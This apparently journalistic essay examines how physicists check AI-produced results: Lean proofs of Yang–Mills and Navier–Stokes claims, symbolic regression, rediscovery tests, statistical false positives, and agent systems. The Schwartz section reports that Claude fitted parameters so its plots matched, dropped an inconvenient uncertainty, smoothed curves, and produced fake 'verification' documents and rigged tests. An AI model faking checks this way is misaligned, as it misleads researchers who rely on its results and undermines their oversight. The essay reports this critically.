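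The committee endorsed the proof without fully understanding it. Lean had already checked the steps, so its members could concentrate on the final statement and the definitions it uses. This took five specialists about two weeks after the announcement. A referee checking 1,147 pages of new mathematics by hand would probably have needed many months, judging by how long it took to check Wiles's 129 pages.

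Woit noted that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it back into a readable explanation. On 25 November the committee released everything else it held.

### A theorem that was too weak

In the statement accompanying this release, Douglas and colleagues said the hard part was deciding whether the theorem in the code was the one OpenAI had announced. OpenAI's first version was "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed.

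Arithmetic has an easy example of a theorem that is too weak. Suppose someone claims to have factored 8,051 and offers a Lean proof that there are two whole numbers whose product is 8,051. The proof could use 1 and 8,051 and still be valid. The theorem should have required both numbers to be larger than one.

A theorem about quantum fields can go wrong in the same way if it states only that some theory satisfies the axioms. The simplest such theory is a free field, whose particles pass through one another without effect. Earlier in 2026, Douglas and others had used AI assistants to formalise a proof that a free field with massive particles satisfies one standard list of axioms in four dimensions. That theory even has a mass gap, since its only particle has mass. So a formal theorem must also connect the theory it constructs to Yang–Mills theory, and physicists have no universally accepted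 list of tests for that connection.

Lean could not detect that the theorem proved less than was announced. It also could not detect a problem that Douglas and colleagues found: OpenAI's submission did not properly acknowledge the earlier work on which the construction rests.

Douglas and colleagues thought these problems were a good reason to hold such material back briefly, so that people can read it alongside an account of what it establishes. They compared the delay to the few days that moderators of a public archive may take to review a new paper. But they also concluded that a group applying such a policy should not set it, and promised not to delay further releases until physicists had discussed the matter openly. Critics could reply that OpenAI had publicised the claim at once, so for a month the public had no way to test an extraordinary announcement.

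### The dispute over weak existence

Woit mainly objected to OpenAI's claim that it had solved the existence half of the prize problem. He argued that the Lean code proves only what mathematicians call weak existence, which Jaffe and Witten's problem statement specifically rules out.

Weak existence relies on a property called compactness. The sequence 0.9, −0.9, 0.99, −0.99, 0.999, −0.999 and so on, for example, never settles down, but it always stays between −1 and 1. A standard theorem guarantees that any sequence confined to a fixed range contains a part that does settle down. Here the positive terms approach 1 and the negative terms approach −1. The theorem shows that a limit exists, but doesn't identify it or show whether there is only one.

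Something similar can work for quantum fields. If the important quantities stay within fixed bounds as the grid becomes finer and the box grows, they approach a limit along some sequence of those grids and boxes. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the paper accompanying the code acknowledges that it proves neither that the infinite-volume limit is unique nor that there is a mass gap.

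A limit can also lose properties that every earlier step had. The numbers ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on are all greater than zero, but their limit is zero. Similarly, every grid could describe interacting particles with a mass gap while the limit lacked interactions, a gap, or both. For example, Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin published a proof in 2021 that the four-dimensional Ising model at its critical temperature becomes in the limit a free field, which has no interactions. A proof must therefore show both that the limit exists and that it has the required properties.

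Some models correctly have more than one limit. Below its critical temperature, a magnet in the Ising model can end up with most of its arrows pointing up or most pointing down, depending on the conditions at its edges, and both outcomes are physically real. But physicists expect pure Yang–Mills theory to have a single lowest-energy state, so a proof that doesn't rule out several does not establish everything they believe about it.

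Jaffe and Witten reject weak existence "unless one also uses other techniques to establish properties of the limit", such as the mass gap and the axioms. If this means that a solver must prove the mass gap too, nobody can solve the existence half separately by this route, and OpenAI's claim fails. If it means only that a solver must establish enough properties to make the limit a recognisable Yang–Mills theory, the committee's stronger tests might be enough. Woit takes the stricter view and says that OpenAI has proved neither the mass gap nor anything comparable.

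The committee's statement of 25 November doesn't mention the exclusion, but its account of the stronger tests is a partial answer to Woit, because those tests concern the properties of the limit. Jaffe, who wrote the exclusion with Witten, was on the committee that judged that the existence half of the problem had been solved. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". Neither seems to have treated the exclusion as a reason to dismiss the result.

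When they wrote the problem statement, nobody knew of any interacting theory in four dimensions that satisfied the axioms, and they said that even a construction in a finite volume "would represent a major breakthrough". OpenAI's proof appears to go beyond a finite volume, so it looks like a major result in mathematical physics that OpenAI overstated. It doesn't win the prize, which requires proving the mass gap.

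Witten doubted that the proof would change how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory. He expected more from a proof of the mass gap, which might help explain why quarks are always bound inside particles such as protons. The AI could build on Balaban's methods to prove existence, but Witten knew of no similar starting point for the mass gap. He guessed that such a proof was "pretty far off".

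Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, drew a similar distinction, according to Head Topics. For Yang–Mills theory, researchers already had a fixed target, a known theory and a strategy, and a computer could check the answer line by line. For a quantum theory of gravity, they would first have to choose the right physical principles. The committee found it hard to match a Lean theorem to a problem that two experts had written down 25 years earlier, and quantum gravity has no agreed problem statement to match.

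### Quarks and a unified theory

The documents released on 25 November also covered OpenAI's claims about QCD and the Standard Model. Douglas and colleagues marked every item as unassessed, listed the problems they knew about, and said that releasing the material was not an endorsement. Their finding of 10 November applies only to pure Yang–Mills theory.

For QCD, the manuscript adds quarks to the grid using a standard method that Kenneth Wilson introduced in the 1970s. Woit complained that it contains nothing about the physics people most want to derive from QCD, such as the small mass of the pion or the confinement of quarks. An existence proof doesn't have to derive these things, but without those derivations or some other test, it is hard to tell whether the resulting theory is the QCD that physicists use.

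The "unified completion of the Standard Model" is a version of the unified theory SU(5). A rigorous construction would be notable, because SU(5) treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and physicists have struggled for decades to formulate such theories on a grid. But Woit pointed out that OpenAI's version has no Higgs field. In the usual SU(5) theory, Higgs fields separate the single force into the three that physicists observe and give particles their masses. Woit found no substitute for them in the manuscript and concluded that the construction has nothing to do with the Standard Model. Even with Higgs fields, the simplest SU(5) theory conflicts with experiment, because it predicts that protons decay too quickly.

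Woit's criticism seems right if OpenAI's phrase means a theory that reproduces known physics. In that case, the description would be wrong even if the SU(5) proof were flawless, and a reader could find that out by checking which fields the theory contains, without reading the proof.

### Navier–Stokes and its two proofs

A Lean proof can also fail to match the paper published with it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claimed to solve another of the Clay Institute's problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water and air, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's system produced a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop making sense, after a finite time. Krippendorf and colleagues say the result concerns the forced equations,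 in which an outside force pushes on the fluid. The official problem statement allows such a force if it varies smoothly.

OpenAI released a paper and a Lean version together, but a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported on 6 October that the two don't correspond. Many readers would have assumed that the code checked the paper's argument. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the problem is unlikely to be fatal, because the Lean code seems to contain a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

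If so, the theorem is secure, provided the formal statement is the right one. But Lean has checked only the proof in the code, and the paper's argument could contain an error that the code avoids. Mathematicians who want to learn from the paper how the singularity forms, or adapt its method to other equations, still have to check its steps by hand.

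## What can data already in hand settle?

Lean can check a proof that a singularity follows from the Navier–Stokes equations, but only measurements can show that the equations describe water. In many cases, the measurements needed to test a theory have existed for years. But a formula may match old data by luck, or because its author kept adjusting it until it fit.

### Growing a formula

Symbolic regression, the automated search for a short formula that fits data, treats each formula as a tree. The tree for D × √D has a multiplication sign at the top. One branch below it ends in D, and the other leads to a square root sign with a second D beneath it, which makes four parts in all. A program can cut a branch off one tree and attach it to another, and the result is still a formula.

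Some of these programs imitate evolution, including PySR, one of the tools that Cornelio and colleagues review. In outline, the search works like this:

1. The program creates a large population of random trees and measures how badly each one fits the data.
2. It copies the better trees with random changes, such as turning a plus sign into a multiplication sign, replacing a branch, or swapping branches between two trees.
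3. It discards some of the worse trees to make room for the copies, and repeats the cycle many times.

If the program judged formulas only by how well they fit the data, it would favour ever longer ones, because another adjustable term can nearly always reduce the error a bit more. So it also penalises length, or keeps the best formula of each length and lets a person choose among them.

### Kepler's third law from six planets

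In 1619, Johannes Kepler published a rule connecting a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, with the time it takes to go round, T. He knew of six planets. Their modern values, in multiples of the Earth's distance and in years, are:

| Planet | D | T | D × √D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.881 |
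| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 11.868 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.447 | 29.452 |

A program given only the D and T columns might try these formulas for T:

| Formula | Parts in the tree | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 37% |
| D × D | 3 | 69% |
| D × √D | 4 | under 0.1% |
| Polynomial with six adjustable numbers | 21 | 0 |

One route to the right answer starts with D, changes it to D × D, then replaces the second D with √D. The middle step makes the fit worse, so a program that kept only its best formula would never reach the answer by this route. Keeping a large population preserves unpromising formulas that later changes can turn into good ones.

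The polynomial fits all six planets exactly, because six adjustable numbers can match any six periods. But it fails for Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781 and which has a distance of 19.19 astronomical units and a period of 84.0 years. From that distance, Kepler's rule gives a period of 84.1 years, while the polynomial gives about minus 600 years.

Kepler's rule is slightly off for Jupiter and Saturn, and Newton's theory of gravity explains why. It gives T² = D³/(1 + m), where m is the planet's mass as a fraction of the Sun's. For Jupiter, m is about 1/1,047, which lowers the predicted period from 11.868 to 11.862 years. Symbolic regression could not have found this correction from the table, which has no column for mass. It could only have added spurious terms in D. Cornelio and colleagues describe a program, AI-Hilbert, that searches for formulas consistent with both the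 data and a set of axioms, but somebody has to know the axioms first.

The table also leaves out most of Kepler's work. He started with about twenty years of Tycho Brahe's records of where the planets appeared in the sky. To turn these positions into distances from the Sun, Kepler had to put the Sun at the centre and work out the shapes of the orbits. Anyone who gives a computer the D and T columns has already decided which two quantities matter.

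This part has been harder for computers. In 2022, researchers reported a program for estimating how many variables describe a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another. The correct answer is four: two angles and the speeds at which they change. Big Think's *No, AI did not discover a new type of physics* reports that the program gave two estimates, about 7 and about 4 to 5, and compares the program unfavourably with an undergraduate.

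### Equations a model may remember

In the best-known test of symbolic regression, Max Tegmark and his student Silviu-Marian Udrescu generated data from 100 equations in *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*. Their program, AI Feynman, recovered all 100, according to Deccan Herald's *Can a computer devise a theory of everything*. Scoring it took almost no effort because the researchers already had the answers. But starting from known equations also guaranteed that there was a neat formula to find, in exactly the variables the program was given, and a physicist with new measurements has no such guarantee.

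Language models add another problem because their training data probably includes the textbook answer. A model given columns labelled "distance from the Sun" and "orbital period" can produce Kepler's third law without using the numbers.

*LLM-SRBench*, a collection of 239 problems released in 2025, is designed to prevent this. Some of its problems put known equations into unfamiliar forms. A simple example would be rewriting Kepler's rule to give a planet's distance in terms of its period, D = T^(2/3). According to *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), another 128 are synthetic, with 43 in physics, 36 in chemistry, 25 in materials science and 24 in biology.

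These problems still give the model a lot of help. The benchmark keeps the scientific context, including what the variables stand for. A similar test in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) also gives the model a task description and a few simple example formulas to start from. *A-SR* (2026), which describes a symbolic regression system built from language models, warns that rewritten equations can keep recognisable pieces and that task descriptions can give hints. For instance, anyone who knows some astronomy would recognise the power of 2/3.

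Even a correct new formula may not show much scientific insight. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026) points out that scientific context can help a model pick good candidates without producing any structure that a fixed library of standard terms lacks. A conventional program with the same library might have found the formula too, with enough time. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, try to separate reasoning from memory by stripping the technical vocabulary from known discoveries and presenting them as puzzles.

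A program that passed all these tests would be good at finding laws like Kepler's, which describe a pattern without explaining it. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of discovery in physics: new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They list AI examples of the first two, including formulas for scattering amplitudes, but put a question mark in place of an example for the third. They think AI systems most lack the ability to ask the right questions and invent the principles that guide a new theory.

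### Particle families from a table

In *Rediscovering the Standard Model with AI*, physicists at New York University Abu Dhabi tried a rediscovery test that didn't depend on a language model's memory (Abdelhaq, Piantadosi and Quevedo, 2025). They gave simple pattern-finding programs the measured properties of particles and looked for the groups that physicists had found in the 1960s.

In the main experiment, the programs received each particle's mass, spin and lifetime. One program drew a flat map that put similar particles close together, and another divided the map into five groups, a number the researchers had chosen. The particles that interact through the strong force mostly fell into the families of the Eightfold Way, a classification from 1961. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfectly separate groups, the map scored 0.6 and the original data 0.5. A different method, which didn't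 need the number of groups in advance, found similar families.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because each of the four families has a different spin, so sorting the table by spin alone would give the same four. Abdelhaq and colleagues anticipated this objection and added electrons, neutrinos and their relatives, which have the same spin as the proton but belong to none of the families. The electron and neutrinos formed a group of their own, and the heavier muon and tau fell outside it. So the programs did more than sort by spin, but the result still depended heavily on which columns the researchers chose.

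In a more convincing experiment, they used only lists of what each particle decays into, including the later decays of the products. The resulting map separated baryons (relatives of the proton) from mesons, which are usually lighter, because a baryon's chain of decays always ends in a proton or a neutron. The program recovered signs of a conserved quantity, baryon number, without having it as an input.

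The NYU Abu Dhabi researchers took their values from a modern database, although WAM's *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026) reported that they used data from particle discoveries of the 1950s and 1960s. Their table includes the omega-minus, discovered in 1964, although they describe the particles in the main experiment as those known before 1960.

The Eightfold Way's great success was predicting the omega-minus. The theory called for ten particles in one family, but only nine were known. Their masses rose in steps of about 150 MeV (a unit used for particle masses), from 1,232 to about 1,385 and then 1,533, so the tenth should have been at about 1,680. Experimenters looked for it and found it at 1,672. A program that starts with the omega-minus in its table can't repeat this prediction.

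Abdelhaq and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the groups to known families themselves, and that the programs did not identify the underlying symmetry. A physicist in 1960 with the same map would have had to work out what the groups meant.

### A model that stops in 1911

Another way to test whether an AI system can make discoveries is to keep the answer out of its training. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a system on human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would count success as a sign of human-level general intelligence, according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026). *The Einstein Test* (2025) had proposed something similar, with a committee to ensure that nobody steered the system towards the answer during training.

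The training cut-off year matters a lot. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity, the idea that a person falling freely feels no gravity, and a first calculation of how the Sun's gravity bends light. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that AI systems lack a way to invent this kind of starting idea. But according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. A model trained up to 1911 would have several of those assumptions in its training data, so a system that passed with a 1904 cut-off would be much more impressive.

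The language model Talkie-1930 shows how difficult such a test would be to run. Alec Radford, David Duvenaud and Nick Levine led the team that trained it on English texts from before 1931. Those texts include fifteen years of writing about general relativity, so the model can't be used for Hassabis's test. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein's Relativity?* reports that the project also ran into data leakage, in which later knowledge slips into the training text. A modern preface in a scanned copy of an old book would be enough to cause it. Preparing a fair test would take far more work than scoring the answer, because somebody has to find such leaks among billions of words.

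The same approach can test whether a system chooses good questions. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a system that generates questions from papers published before a cut-off date. The system's score depends on what researchers in the field did in the five years after that date. This measure is convenient, but it misses good questions that everybody overlooked.

### Mercury's extra 43 seconds

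Old data can be strong evidence for a new theory when the theory leaves nothing to adjust. Mercury's orbit is the standard example. In November 1915, Einstein found that general relativity makes a planet's orbit turn slightly more on each circuit than Newton's theory does. The extra angle is:

6πGM / (c²D(1 − e²))

G is the strength of gravity, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light and e describes how stretched the orbit is. Astronomers and physicists had already measured all of them. For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.477 kilometres, and for Mercury, D(1 − e²) is 55.5 million kilometres. The formula gives an extra 0.1035 seconds of arc per orbit. Mercury orbits the Sun about 415 times a century, so the total is 43 seconds of arc per century, the amount astronomers had been unable to explain.

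Adjusting Newton's law could give the same number. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. In 1894, the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested raising the power from 2 to 2.00000016, which makes Mercury's orbit turn by an extra 43 seconds of arc per century. But Hall had chosen the power to give this result, so Mercury's orbit was no evidence for his idea.

Other existing data could still test Hall's law. Under that law, every orbit would turn by the same extra angle per circuit. The Moon goes round the Earth about 1,337 times a century, so its orbit would turn by an extra 138 seconds of arc in that time. In the early 1900s, Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion were precise enough to rule this out, and they required no new instrument.

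Most astronomers had first tried to explain Mercury's orbit with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. This was reasonable, because Urbain Le Verrier had predicted Neptune's position the same way in 1846, from irregularities in the motion of Uranus. Zahavy argues that an AI system built to reduce errors would also have added a planet to explain Mercury. No one could have told from the orbit alone that this was a mistake. Einstein's formula matched the orbit without an extra planet, but he did not arrive at general relativity by searching for formulas that fitted Mercury.

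Physicists still wanted a prediction whose outcome Einstein could not have known in advance. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) calls the Mercury result a very good "postdiction" and contrasts it with the bending of starlight, which astronomers went to observe during the 1919 eclipse.

### A rule that worked until Neptune

A successful prediction doesn't always mean that a rule is right either. In the eighteenth century, Johann Titius and Johann Bode publicised a pattern in the planets' distances. Start with 0.4 for Mercury. For the other planets, take 0.3, double it as many times as necessary, and add 0.4:

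| Object | Rule | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (discovered 1801) | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.54 |
| Uranus (discovered 1781) | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune (discovered 1846) | 38.8 | 30.1 |

The Titius–Bode rule predates the discovery of Uranus and gives the planet's distance from the Sun to within about 2 per cent. Astronomers then searched the gap between Mars and Jupiter and found Ceres, the largest asteroid, almost exactly where the rule put it. In 1801 the rule would have looked like a law of nature, but it put Neptune almost 30 per cent too far away. Kepler's third law, in contrast, correctly gives Neptune a period of 165 years.

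Symbolic regression would probably have ranked the Titius–Bode rule highly, since it is short and fitted every known planet for decades. But no theory explained why distances should double, and someone who tries enough simple patterns on a short list of numbers will probably find one that fits.

### Ten thousand wrong hypotheses

Physicists measure surprise in sigma, the typical size of a random variation. If a hypothesis is wrong and there is no real effect, chance alone will still produce an apparent effect of three sigma or more about once in 741 tests. If an AI system tests 10,000 wrong hypotheses, each on independent data, about 13 will therefore pass:

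| | Three sigma | Five sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false pass | 1 in 741 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Expected passes among 10,000 wrong hypotheses | 13 | 0.003 |
| Expected passes among 1,000,000 | 1,350 | 0.3 |

Particle physicists usually require five sigma before they claim a discovery, partly for this reason. Another remedy is to hold some data back. If the 13 survivors had to pass again at three sigma on that data, the expected number of false passes would be 13 divided by 741, or about 0.02. Both remedies work only if researchers are honest about how many hypotheses they tried, because a paper that reported one of the 13 and left out the other 9,999 attempts would look convincing.

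The arithmetic also assumes that the tests are independent. If researchers test all 10,000 hypotheses on the same data, the errors can occur together. Suppose every hypothesis predicts a particle of the same mass, and random variation produces a bump at that mass. Then all 10,000 could pass, and adding more hypotheses would not make the bump any more likely to be real.

### The 750 GeV excess

In December 2015, the two largest experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected with a combined energy of about 750 GeV (billion electronvolts). This could have been a sign of a new particle about six times as heavy as the Higgs boson. The excess was 3.6 sigma in ATLAS and 2.6 sigma in CMS.

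These are local figures, calculated as if the experimenters had looked at only one energy. A 3.6 sigma excess at a chosen energy happens by chance about once in 6,300 tries. But if a bump could appear at any of 100 separate energies, the chance of seeing one that large somewhere is about 1 in 63. Seeing a similar excess in both experiments was more interesting than seeing it in one, but still well short of a discovery.

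Theorists responded with more than 500 papers proposing explanations, according to *The FERMIACC* (Agrawal, Craig and colleagues, 2026). Constructing a theory that fitted the excess was not hard, because the theorist could set the new particle's mass to 750 GeV and adjust the strengths of its interactions to produce the right number of photon pairs. Such a theory could also cancel its anomalies and pass the other internal checks.

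In August 2016, both experiments reported on several times as much data, and the excess had disappeared. The 500 papers had not been evidence that it was real, because they were all explanations of the same few photon pairs. Physicists needed eight months and a running collider to learn that the excess was a random variation. For a small excess in archived data from a closed collider, they may never get more data.

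### Agents that propose new particles

Agrawal and three colleagues, including Nathaniel Craig, who had praised the gluon result, have now automated much of what those theorists did. Their system, the FERMIACC, reads a paper from a collider experiment and tries to explain any unusual feature in the data. It uses agents (language models that can run other software) built with OpenAI's tools, and the four thank an OpenAI team for its support.

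One agent proposes a theory with new particles. A second criticises it on six points, such as whether it is new, whether it is consistent, and whether every mass and interaction strength has a justification, and a third revises it. When the criticism stops, standard physics programs check that the equations respect the required symmetries, then simulate the collisions and the detector. They also apply the experiment's rules for selecting collisions and count how many simulated collisions pass. A language model's arguments can't change this count, because it comes from the simulation. But an agent writes the code for the selection rules, so a mistake in that code could make the count wrong.

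The team first tried the system on the 750 GeV excess. Its proposals covered most of the kinds of theory physicists had published at the time, but those papers were probably in the underlying model's training data. The team then tried more recent excesses that had attracted less attention. Two, each with a local significance of 3.9 sigma, were in collisions that produced four jets, or sprays of particles. Another, at 2.8 sigma, involved two jets and an electron. The system's explanations for all three differed from those in the experimental papers.

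Both explanations for the four-jet excesses predicted too few collisions, as did one of those for the 750 GeV excess. In each case, the system made the new particle interact too weakly with gluons, so the simulated collider produced too few of the particles to account for the excess. Agrawal and colleagues suggest feeding the results back to the system so that it can correct such mistakes. The corrected theory would presumably predict the right number of collisions, but the match would be weak evidence for the theory, for the same reason that Mercury's orbit was weak evidence for Hall's law.

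Checking the theories against other searches would be more informative. A new particle that explains one excess usually has effects elsewhere, which experiments may already have ruled out. For example, the team expects searches for pairs of the new particle to constrain its explanation of the excess with an electron. The current system doesn't make these comparisons, though the team proposes adding them. It also doesn't yet test its simulations by reproducing results from the experimental papers, so their accuracy for each search is unknown.

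*Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) describes other agents that started with a dataset and earlier papers, and reproduced published measurements of the Higgs boson and of the strong and weak forces. They used public data from CMS and from LEP, a CERN collider that closed in 2000. This shows that agents can do much of the routine work of analysis, but the published answers were available, as they are for textbook equations.

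*Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes an attempt to limit this problem. The researchers asked an agent to reconstruct a quantity from an earlier study of a planned Chinese collider. They gave it the aim, the steps and the conventions, but told it not to adjust its work to match the published numbers. Withholding the numbers would have been safer than relying on that instruction. The test also covered only one type of collision, used simulated data, and had people supervising the agent.

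With agents like these, a physicist could test a new idea against dozens of past experiments without spending months on each. The agents would be most useful for rejecting theories. Agrawal and colleagues point out that infinitely many theories agree with any set of measurements at a given energy and precision, so even a perfect search of the archives would leave many candidates. Physicists need data at higher energies or with greater precision to choose among them.

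## What does checking cost when no program can do it?

Most papers in theoretical physics come with no automatic test like a collider simulation, which can reject a theory that predicts too few collisions, or Lean, which can reject a proof with a missing step. A typical paper contains a long derivation and some approximations that its author considers reasonable, so an expert has to read it to find out whether it is right. Physicists who have given derivations to AI systems have begun to describe how much work this reading takes.

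### A prediction that goes to infinity

Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, spent the last two weeks of December 2025 guiding Claude through a calculation about the strong force. He allowed himself only to type instructions, not to edit files or paste in his own calculations. In *Vibe physics*, his account on Anthropic's website, he explains that he chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, so that he could check every step.

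When an electron meets a positron (its antiparticle), the two can turn into quarks and gluons, which in turn produce sprays of particles. The C-parameter is a number that describes the shape of this debris. It is 0 when everything flies out along one line and 1 when the debris spreads evenly in all directions. For three particles of negligible mass, it is:

C = 6(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃) / (x₁x₂x₃)

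Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the particles' energies, scaled to add up to 2. C is largest when the three particles share the energy equally, so that each x is 2/3 and C = 6(1/3)³/(2/3)³ = 3/4. A value above 3/4 requires a fourth particle.

This limit causes trouble for physicists' usual successive approximations. The lowest one predicts that the number of collisions drops suddenly to zero at C = 3/4. The next allows a fourth particle, but its prediction goes to infinity as C approaches 3/4 from above, growing with the square of the logarithm of C − 3/4. Physicists fix this with resummation, which adds up the largest terms from every level of approximation and gives a smooth curve. They had already done this for two similar measures of shape. In *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory*, Schwartz (2026) does it for the C-parameter and credits Claude with doing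 all the calculations and preparing the manuscript under his supervision.

### Three days to a draft

Schwartz had Claude, GPT and Gemini draw up a plan of 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude went through the stages in about two and a half hours, although it skipped half of the first stage until Schwartz pointed this out. By the end of the third day, it had produced a 20-page draft with equations, references and plots. The plots agreed with EVENT2, an older program that simulates such collisions.

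When Schwartz read the draft, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. A later plot was supposed to show the uncertainty from three sources, but Claude had left one out because it looked too large, and had then smoothed the curve. Schwartz calls this faking. A comparison with a simulation is a sound check only if the system under test can't tamper with it, and in this project Claude wrote the derivation, the code and the plots.

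Asking Claude to check its own work didn't solve the problem. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas reproduced known results at low orders, Claude wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. In one piece of code, it replaced a complicated formula with a simple product that was bound to agree with the known result in the test case, so the agreement didn't show that the original formula was right. It also tended to stop after finding one error. Schwartz learned to repeat the request until Claude found no new errors, but serious ones still remained.

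The worst error was in the factorisation formula, on which the rest of the paper depended. This formula splits the probability of a collision outcome into factors that physicists can calculate one at a time. One factor describes the production of the first three particles, three more describe the jets they turn into, and the last describes low-energy particles radiated between the jets. Claude had copied the jet factors from a different physical system without changing them. But when the C-parameter is near 3/4, it depends on the square of each particle's momentum out of the plane of the three jets, and nobody had calculated jet factors for that.

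Schwartz didn't notice the mistake at first because the formula looked natural, and it took him hours to confirm that it was the source of the problem. He then told Claude in two sentences that this part was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet factor from first principles, which it did.

Schwartz found many of the other mistakes by taking Claude through the field's standard checks. For example, each factor depends on an arbitrary energy scale, but their product must not. Claude hadn't known which checks to run, but could do each one in about five minutes once Schwartz named it. He would have expected a student who didn't know the method to need two weeks. Every check revealed errors. EVENT2 could not have replaced these checks, because it covers only the first two levels of approximation, and the point of resummation is to include the rest.

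Getting the results right took about a week, and the project went through more than 110 drafts and 36 million tokens. Schwartz estimates that he spent roughly 50 to 60 hours supervising Claude and that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI, so he finished roughly six to eleven times as fast, even with the checking. He has ties to Anthropic, which has since given him free use of its models, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. But his account is hardly flattering to Claude. A user with less expertise would probably have accepted the first professional-looking draft, which contained a wrong formula.

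### Why a + b = 1

Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Francesco Zamponi had an easier job checking Claude's work, because they already knew the answer. Both study jamming, the transition at which a disordered packing of spheres locks into a rigid solid. In 2014 they and three colleagues worked out a theory of jamming in infinitely many dimensions, where the problem becomes simpler. Three numbers in the theory determine how quantities such as the gaps between spheres behave near the transition:

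- a = 0.29213…
- b = 0.70787…
- c = 0.41574…

The team could prove that b = (1 + c)/2. They also found that a + b = 1 to whatever precision they calculated, but couldn't prove it. A proof would connect their theory with the work of Matthieu Wyart and his collaborators, who had started from the balance of forces in a barely stable packing and predicted a relation between the gaps and the forces. That relation follows from a + b = 1.

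*Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2017) had already derived an equivalent relation indirectly, by requiring two limiting solutions to match, and remarked that a proof directly from the equations for a, b and c should also be possible. Parisi and Zamponi (2026) give that direct proof in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming* and say that Claude derived it with minimal supervision. Their conversation with Claude took 40 prompts, most of them about a program for solving the equations numerically. They asked for a proof only at the end.

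The equations contain a function f, which falls from 1 to 0, and another function p, which is always positive. Claude's idea was to multiply the equation for p by f(1 − f) and integrate. Most of the terms cancel, leaving:

c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K

D, N and K are three integrals involving f and p. The 2014 theory required D to equal 2N, so the left side is zero, which means either K is zero or a + b = 1. K is the integral of p × f(1 − f). If f stays between 0 and 1, this integrand is never negative and K must be positive, so a + b = 1. But the equation for f also has solutions that go below zero, and the proof needs a separate argument to show that these are not the physical ones.

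Parisi and Zamponi checked the proof and pointed out some inconsistencies in an early version, which Claude corrected. Zamponi told Physics World (*AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*) that the first version took an essentially correct path but contained minor mathematical errors and needed several rounds of refinement. The two physicists also cut passages they found obscure and unnecessary. They don't say how long this took, but the argument fits in a few pages and they had known the equations for more than a decade.

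A computer can test part of the proof. The equation with D, N and K holds for any c between 0 and 1, including values for which a + b isn't 1, so a reader with a program like Claude's could compare both sides numerically at several values of c. This would almost certainly reveal an algebraic mistake. A reader still has to check the other steps. The proof also assumes several things, which Parisi and Zamponi list, including the existence of the solution that the 2014 theory describes. The result is convincing by the standards of theoretical physics, but in Lean it would be a theorem with several unproved conditions.

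They had missed the proof because they were looking for a deeper connection between the two functions and had never tried this simple approach. Other problems may well have short solutions that specialists have overlooked. Specialists could follow such solutions at once, so confirming them would take little time.

### Fifty unpublished problems

Checkers can avoid reading a derivation by asking a question whose answer somebody already knows. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. They estimate that a leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less without AI, and that specialists in neighbouring fields would take much longer. Contributors often adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers to give a different answer. For example, one problem that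 moves a black hole calculation from five dimensions to four took an author of the original paper about a day.

Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, so Chandra and colleagues converted the answers to numbers that a program could compare. In a problem about hypothetical particles called axions turning into light inside a solid, they specified the axion's mass and speed and asked for the rate. Five agents tried all the problems once with web search and once without:

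| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without | Cost with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $180 for both runs |

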